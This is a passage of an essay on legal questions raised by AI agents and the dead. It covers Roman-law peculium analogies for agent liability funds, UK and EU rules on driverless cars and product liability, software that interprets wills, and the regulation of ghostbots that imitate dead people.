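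In *Back to (for) the Future*, Deibel (2021) replies that studying the analogy is not a defence of slavery, which she calls immoral then and now. She wants to understand legal ideas that survive in modern law, not to revive the Roman institutions. Heine and Quintavalla also say that Roman law is not a blueprint. They are interested in the narrower problem of an owner who relies on an agent whose decisions he cannot fully predict or control.

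Katz's footnotes contain a better reply to Gunkel's criticism. A Roman son under his father's authority also could not own property but could have a peculium, so the device did not depend on slavery. The modern scheme doesn't either. An identity, a fund and an insurer would work just as well without the Roman precedent, and Pagallo thinks lawmakers can provide them without making robots legal persons. Gunkel's criticism therefore weakens the "electronic slave" metaphor more than the case for the fund. It would be much more serious if software could suffer, because a register does not benefit the agent.

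### Injuries to strangers and driverless cars

A trader can check an agent's fund before deciding whether to deal with it, but a pedestrian has no such choice before a car hits her. It would be hard to justify limiting her compensation to an amount the car's owner chose. The fund does not solve this problem, and Katz says he is discussing contractual liability.

Katz mentions the Roman rule for wrongs by slaves, under which a master had to hand the slave over to the victim, though master and victim usually agreed on a payment instead. He wonders whether someone injured by a robot might become its owner. He also sees that the rule is flawed because a slave's value had nothing to do with the harm, just as a cheap delivery robot can cause a very expensive injury.

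Heine and Quintavalla would add liability insurance for harm outside contracts. Cursi (2026), in *IA*, finds a principle in Roman law that is more useful than a cap. Under it, responsibility should fall on whoever can best bear the cost, which for a driverless car is unlikely to be the passenger.

Easton's *Autonomous Vehicles* surveys the law and regulation of self-driving cars. It predates Britain's main statute on the subject, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, but the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 already covered compensation. Under the 2018 Act, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer. The victim does not have to prove what went wrong in the software.

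The 2024 Act requires self-driving vehicles to drive at least as safely as careful and competent human drivers. Each authorised vehicle must have a company, the "authorised self-driving entity", that answers to the regulator for how it drives. A person in the driving seat generally cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives itself, but keeps other duties, such as insuring it. If a vehicle needs nobody in the driving seat, a licensed operator takes on responsibilities for the journey.

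Like Katz's register, this system links the car to an identified party and an insurer without making the car a legal person. But registration is compulsory, and British motor insurance must cover injuries to other people without a financial limit. Most of the Act needs detailed regulations before it can work. In June 2025 the government said it would allow small pilots of driverless taxi and bus services from spring 2026 and planned to implement the full Act in the second half of 2027.

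### EU law and AI agents in late 2026

The EU has not created electronic persons, and it has dropped a more modest plan, the AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022 and which would have made it easier for victims to prove fault. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it expected to withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement", as Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) reports. It formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive* page.

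The EU has updated its 1985 product liability rules. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the new directive into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. The directive extends strict liability to stand-alone software, so a victim must show that the product was defective but not that anyone was careless (Gibson Dunn, *EU Product Liability Directive*, 2026). The new rules cover products placed on the market after that date. Older products stay under the previous rules unless a later substantial modification or update brings them within the new ones (Product Law Perspective, 2026), which could matter a great deal for software.

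This helps people injured by an AI agent more than people who lose money through one. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that a company selling an agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for harm to people, but not for lost money. It contrasts this with JPMorgan, which leaves an AI agent's losses with the customer. The seller of the coffee machines could not use the directive to recover the £4,000 they might lose. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, October 2026) reported that members of the European Parliament were split over whether to bring back separate AI liability rules.

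Researchers are proposing arrangements much like Katz's for today's agents. Leibo and colleagues, who mostly work at Google DeepMind, suggest a digital peculium in which agents must have registered capital or insurance. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) sets out an open standard for holding payments in escrow, posting collateral and settling claims when an agent fails at a task. It notes that users now usually pay in advance and bear the remaining risk themselves. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a registrar that links each agent to an identified legal person, without necessarily telling the other party who that is. *Operational Agency* (2026) cites the peculium as a precedent for tracing responsibility back to humans.

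Deciding who is responsible for an agent is easier if someone owns it. Leibo and colleagues describe an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. They would consider limited legal personality for such an agent, and they compare this to maritime law, which lets a court seize and sell a ship when its owner does not appear in court.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) go further in *How to Count AIs* with the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI systems run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued, and every official act would need its digital certificate. In effect, it is an electronic person with assets and a known human owner. They argue that AI systems pursue goals and need money and computing power to achieve them, so the threat of losing those resources would make them more careful. Katz wrote in 2008 that nobody would be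 able to punish software or give it incentives in the foreseeable future. If he is still right, an A-corp could pay damages from its funds, as could be done from a peculium, but only its human owners would have a reason to prevent further accidents.

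## May an AI speak or act for a dead person?

Two chapters of *Future Law*, both written by its editors, are about software that outlives the person it represents. Burkhard Schafer's chapter is about programs that help carry out a dead person's wishes. Lilian Edwards and Edina Harbinja write about what they later called ghostbots, which are chatbots, voices and moving images that imitate someone who has died. In both cases, the person who could best judge whether the software represents them accurately is dead.

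### A will that answers questions

Schafer first set out his idea in *ZombAIs* (2010). By then, researchers in law and AI had mostly given up hope of building a computer judge. Laws are vague so that they can cover unforeseen cases, judges read them in the light of their own values, and courts publish too few decisions to train a program on. Schafer thought wills avoided most of these problems, and he drew an analogy with speech recognition. In 2010, software that had to recognize any bank caller's speech could handle only a small vocabulary, while software that one person had trained on her own voice could handle a much larger one. A computer judge resembles the bank's system because it has to predict the decisions of judges it knows nothing about. A will has one author, who is also the best authority on what she meant, so the program only has to learn about her.

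She would train the program during her lifetime. It asks her standard questions, such as whether she would save a relative or a friend from a burning building. It then proposes its own answers to new questions, and she marks them right or wrong. She decides when it is good enough to represent her, and her marks provide a record of its accuracy. After her death, a judge could consult it about an unclear phrase. Schafer would consider it a success if it predicted her reading better than a judge who never knew her and had only the text.

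The tally of correct answers may mislead, though, because it comes from questions the owner could answer while alive, and a court needs help with events she never imagined. In Schafer's example, he himself leaves his property to "my grandchildren", and after his death it emerges that his son had a secret child. Hundreds of correct answers about burning buildings would not show how he would have reacted to that news.

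Schafer preferred to think of the program as a new way of recording someone's wishes, not as a disembodied mind. He used the word "ZombAI" for a system that seems to speak for its owner while a hacker controls it.

### Digital pharaohs and family AIs

The 2010 program assumes that its owner's values never change, which Schafer admitted was highly unrealistic. In his chapter, *On Living and Undead Wills* (2020), the machine keeps learning after its owner's death. It can answer the heirs' questions and adapt her instructions to new conditions.

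Schafer also notes that people make wills to be remembered as well as to pass on property. He warns that technology could turn everyone into "digital pharaohs", who build pyramids of data as monuments to themselves that the next generation must look after. His "family AIs" are a modern version of the *lares et penates*, the guardian spirits of a Roman household. Schafer, Briggs and colleagues (2023), in *What the Dickens*, explain that these household gods perished if the family dissolved, so carrying out a will served the family's survival as well as the dead person's wishes.

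In an invented example, Ruth leaves £90,000 in trust for "my grandchildren", to be shared equally ten years after her death. She has two, Ana and Ben. After she dies, her son moves in with a woman who has a daughter, Cara, and the couple bring up all three children together. The systems could differ on whether Cara counts as a grandchild.

| Interpreter | Basis for the answer | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
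| Judge with a fixed will | The words and any evidence of what Ruth meant | Cara does not count. Ana and Ben get £45,000 each |
| Judge with the 2010 system | Ruth's training answers, which put upbringing above blood | Cara counts. Each child gets £30,000 |
| Judge with the learning system | Ruth's answers plus ten years of conversations with the family | The couple have separated, and Ana and Ben report that Cara never visits. She no longer counts, and they get £45,000 each |

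The learning system may be right, since Ruth might well have changed her mind. But Ana and Ben each gain £15,000 from what they told it, and nobody can check its answer with Ruth. In the 2010 paper, the owner's approval is the only test of a correct answer. A system that keeps learning after her death can no longer be tested this way, and the further it moves from her own answers, the weaker the case for letting it speak for her. A family AI would not have to present the answer as Ruth's, but it would need a rule on whether Cara belongs to the family that trains it.

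### Too much power for the dead?

Schafer himself raised the main objection in 2010. Even if a program could establish exactly what the dead intended, a society might not want to give the dead that much control over the living. Someone has to find a compromise between respect for the past and the needs of the present, and this may get harder as time passes.

Lawyers call such control the "dead hand". Common-law countries have traditionally limited it through the rule against perpetuities, which restricts how long people can tie up property after they die. Catanzaro (2024), in *Algorithmic Dead Hands*, argues that modern reforms weakened these limits without anticipating software that carries on a dead person's intentions. He fears this could lead to property that nobody can sell, extreme concentrations of wealth and permanent rule by the dead, and he wants lawmakers to reconsider the reforms.

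Much depends on what the software does. If it helps a judge interpret one phrase in a will, its influence ends when the heirs receive their money. A program that advises a trust for a century is much closer to what Catanzaro fears, even if it cannot move money itself.

Schafer's play *Digital Pharaohs* shows how advice could turn into control. In its imagined future, people train "legacy AIs" to guide their descendants. The law allows these programs only to advise, but people follow their advice 73% of the time on average, and the lawyers and bankers who run trusts almost always do, because this lowers their risk of a lawsuit. That incentive is believable, although the figure is invented. One trustee who grew up with the dead man trusts the program over his own memory. Hackers exploit this deference by flooding the programs with fake training answers that make them recommend donations to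 "Save the Penguins".

The play's main characters, a married couple, must vote on whether to delete every legacy AI within 20 years of its owner's death. Dolasilla wants to remember her father in her own way, without a program telling her how things "really" were. She thinks people need a law because they cannot switch off a parent on their own. Her sister would be furious if she did it, and her father's old friends still enjoy talking to his program. Her husband Dwyfan is a climate refugee from the Isle of Lewis and one of the last 27 native speakers of his language. The programs that imitate his mother, grandmother and aunt are among the few he can speak it with. If the vote passes, he could keep their recordings but could no longer ask the programs anything new.

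Schafer leaves the result open. Dwyfan proposes a family AI that each generation could change, "like a well-written constitution". This would address Dolasilla's complaint that her father's program is one man frozen in time. It would help less with the timid trustees, who could use a family's program to avoid responsibility just as easily.

### Three versions of Ash

The dead man in Edwards and Harbinja's chapter, *"Be Right Back"* (2020), has no part in making his program, unlike Schafer's owners, who train their own. The chapter takes its title from an episode of the television series *Black Mirror*. In the episode, Martha's partner Ash dies in a car accident, she discovers she is pregnant, and she recreates him in three stages.

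A service imitates Ash's writing using social media posts, emails and direct messages that Martha can access. Those messages also contain data about his friends, who have not agreed to this use. The GDPR protects only living people, so it covers his friends but not Ash. Copyright may matter more. *Ghost bots and your digital legacy*, a guide by the English law firm Gamlins, explains that a developer who trains a bot on a dead person's copyright material without the estate's permission may infringe that copyright. Martha might not be entitled to give that permission, since an unmarried partner does not automatically inherit under English law.

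**Voice.** The app now adds private photos and videos, and asks Martha for consent. She can agree to the use of her own data, but that does not show that Ash would have agreed to the use of his. English law has no separate image right. It can stop a business from trading on a well-known person's identity, but Ash was not famous. French law protects images more broadly, and some American states protect a dead person's voice and likeness, mostly against commercial use.

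The simulated Ash then suggests that Martha grow him a body, which Edwards and Harbinja call "a tremendous piece of upselling". They think the episode implies a move from the "merely creepy to the possibly illegal" but never discusses that move. Consumer law may be the most useful area of law here, because a company is using an imitation of a dead man to sell his grieving partner another product.

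Such selling already happens. Harbinja, Edwards and McVey (2023) report in *Governing ghostbots* that when one of them set up a chatbot on the app Replika, there were attempts within minutes to sell her pornographic pictures and a Samsung phone. The EU AI Act's transparency duties include telling people that they are dealing with a machine, but this would not help Martha. The simulated Ash jokes from the start that he has no mouth, so she wants him knowing that he is a machine.

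### Why the law protects the dead so poorly

In *Protecting Post-Mortem Privacy* (2013), Edwards and Harbinja noted that post-mortem privacy had received little attention in law, especially in common-law countries. Data protection, property and personality rights each cover part of it, but they often give control to a living person.

The GDPR lets EU countries make their own rules for data about the dead. According to *Governing Ghostbots*, heirs in Italy might be able to have a whole bot deleted, while heirs in Estonia could withdraw consent to the use of the data. France has a system for collecting and storing data after death, as SCL's *Emerging Technologies, Personality Laws and the Dead* notes, but England has nothing comparable. Rights for heirs are useful when a stranger builds the bot, but they do little for the dead person if the heirs themselves want it.

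Property law has the same weakness. Nobody clearly owns personal data, and if heirs did inherit it, they would gain the right to make a ghostbot as well as to stop one. In 2018, Germany's highest civil court ruled that parents who wanted to find out whether their 15-year-old daughter had killed herself could inherit her Facebook account, because her messages were no different in principle from letters or a diary. The same access would give other heirs the material to make a ghostbot. A law for England and Wales recognised digital assets as property in December 2025, but the term usually means things with financial value, such as cryptocurrency.

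Personality rights cover a person's name, image, reputation and dignity. Germany's constitution protects dignity and personality, but in England nobody can sue for defamation on behalf of the dead. Relatives can sometimes use their own right to private life, rather than the dead person's, under the European Convention on Human Rights. In *ML v Slovakia*, a parent won a case on this basis over the publication of "tawdry" photographs of a dead son, who had been a priest.

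Some lawyers think the dead should have only limited protection. *A Right to Be Left Dead*, an American law review article, argues that death greatly weakens a person's claim to privacy and that time weakens it further. Otherwise, the law could prevent later generations from reassessing presidents and pop stars. The article still supports a narrow right against digital reanimation that yields to important interests of the living.

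Schafer and colleagues answer that protecting the dead can leave the living with more information. In 1860 Charles Dickens burnt thousands of letters he had received over more than twenty years. Schafer and colleagues suggest he feared that details scattered across the letters would together identify Nelly Ternan, the young woman at the centre of the scandal over his marriage. If he had trusted the law to protect her after his death, he might have kept most of the letters. But it would have been hard to convince him. He had also asked relatives to destroy the letters he had written to them, but a decade after he died, his daughter and sister-in-law published two volumes of his correspondence.

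### Would a "do not bot me" clause work?

After Microsoft patented a chatbot that could imitate the dead, Edwards and Harbinja took their argument to a wider public in *Chatbots that resurrect the dead*, written with Marisa McVey (Harbinja, Edwards and McVey, 2021). The three warned that people had no way to opt out. They suggested copying the UK's organ donation rules, which treat people as donors unless they object in their lifetime. Under such rules, anyone who had not objected would be treated as having agreed to a ghostbot.

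In January 2022 Mauricio Figueroa, a doctoral student at Edwards's university, discussed the chapter in *Ghostbots, the Quest for Digital Immortality and the Law*, published in JURIST. He contrasted Ash with the customers of HereAfter AI, who sign an agreement and record their own memories before they die. Their consent might settle many of the privacy questions, but Figueroa asked whether a company could make a dead smoker's bot advertise cigarettes, and who would be responsible if a bot told someone they were adopted. HereAfter AI's chief executive had said the company did not plan to sell the data for marketing, but Figueroa considered this only a good intention.

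*Governing Ghostbots* made the idea of an opt-out specific by proposing that people could put a "do not bot me" clause in their will or record the same wish through a platform's tools. This wish would be binding unless there was evidence of a contrary public interest. A searchable register would list these wishes, and any company asked to build a ghostbot would have to check it. A company that ignored a refusal could face civil or even criminal penalties. In *Something strange in the neighbourhood*, Jamieson, a solicitor, has since reported a sudden demand for such clauses.

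These clauses are popular, but one written today may be no more than a request, because English law generally does not enforce personal wishes in a will, such as a wish to be cremated. The executor is the obvious person to enforce it, though the executor may also be the heir who wants the bot. Franz Kafka told his friend and executor Max Brod to destroy his unfinished manuscripts, and Brod kept them because he thought they were too important to burn. The register is meant to avoid this problem by putting the duty on the company, but someone would still have to enforce that duty.

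The clause would probably work best against an established business that sells to the public, and be much harder to enforce against a foreign company or a relative with a folder of old messages and a freely available language model. Platforms also lack a shared electronic system for recognising death certificates from different countries, and the authors consider such a system essential for automatic enforcement.

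If Ash had left such a clause, the authors would side with him, since Martha's grief is private and does not create a public interest. Enforcing the clause is easier to defend against the company than against Martha. A ban on selling her the simulated Ash would deprive her of some comfort, but it would also stop a business from profiting from a man who had refused. To stop her from making a crude chatbot at home, the state would have to police what she does with her own messages, and the harm to Ash is much less clear. The clause would not help Dolasilla, because her father wanted his program and she is the one who wants it to stop.

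### Replica laws and public opinion

The first laws on digital replicas of the dead mainly protected celebrities. *Governing Ghostbots* describes New York's law, which took effect in May 2021 and covered realistic computer-generated performances by dead actors, singers, dancers and musicians who had lived in the state. The protection lasted forty years, but only if a successor registered a claim. As first enacted, the law also let a producer avoid liability by displaying a conspicuous notice that the replica was unauthorised. In 2022, Louisiana banned unauthorised commercial uses of a person's identity, including digital replicas, for fifty years after death. California added replicas of dead personalities to its own law in 2024. None of these laws targets a private chatbot like the first version of Ash.

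The EU AI Act is wider because it also covers people who were never famous, but it requires disclosure rather than permission. Its duty to label deepfakes applies to images, audio and video that resemble "existing persons". *Governing Ghostbots*, which discusses the draft Act, interprets this as covering ghostbots, but expresses doubt that anyone would do much to enforce it against bots on servers outside the EU.

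*Post-mortem privacy and digital legacy* (Harbinja, McVey and Edwards, 2024), a qualitative study of professionals in the field, reported concerns that platforms do not cooperate, national laws differ and existing tools are inadequate. *Digital Remains and Post-mortem Privacy in the UK* (Harbinja, Morse and Edwards, 2025), the first study of its kind in the country, surveyed 1,766 adults. Respondents wanted control over the data they would leave behind, but few knew about or used the tools for managing it.

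In Adam Green's *Who owns our digital afterlife?*, an article for the University of Birmingham, Harbinja also says she was surprised to find that most people would let others into their accounts after death, with different levels of access for different accounts. They would choose people they trust, who are not always their heirs.

If few people use the free tools that Facebook and Google already offer, few are likely to put a "do not bot me" clause in their wills, so the rule for people who leave no instructions will matter more. A simple veto also does not suit someone who would let her sister read her emails but not turn them into a chatbot.

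Harbinja is now co-leading a project at the European Law Institute to write a model law. Cryptocurrency and similar assets would pass to heirs like other property. Personal remains, which include AI imitations, would not count as property, because Harbinja thinks selling them amounts to selling a person. The dead person's decision would come first, and heirs would get access only if the person had made none. Under that rule, Ash's heirs would get access to his messages because he made no decision, so the law would need a separate rule on whether they may use the messages to imitate him. The EU cannot impose the whole scheme, since it can legislate on data protection but leaves inheritance to its member states.
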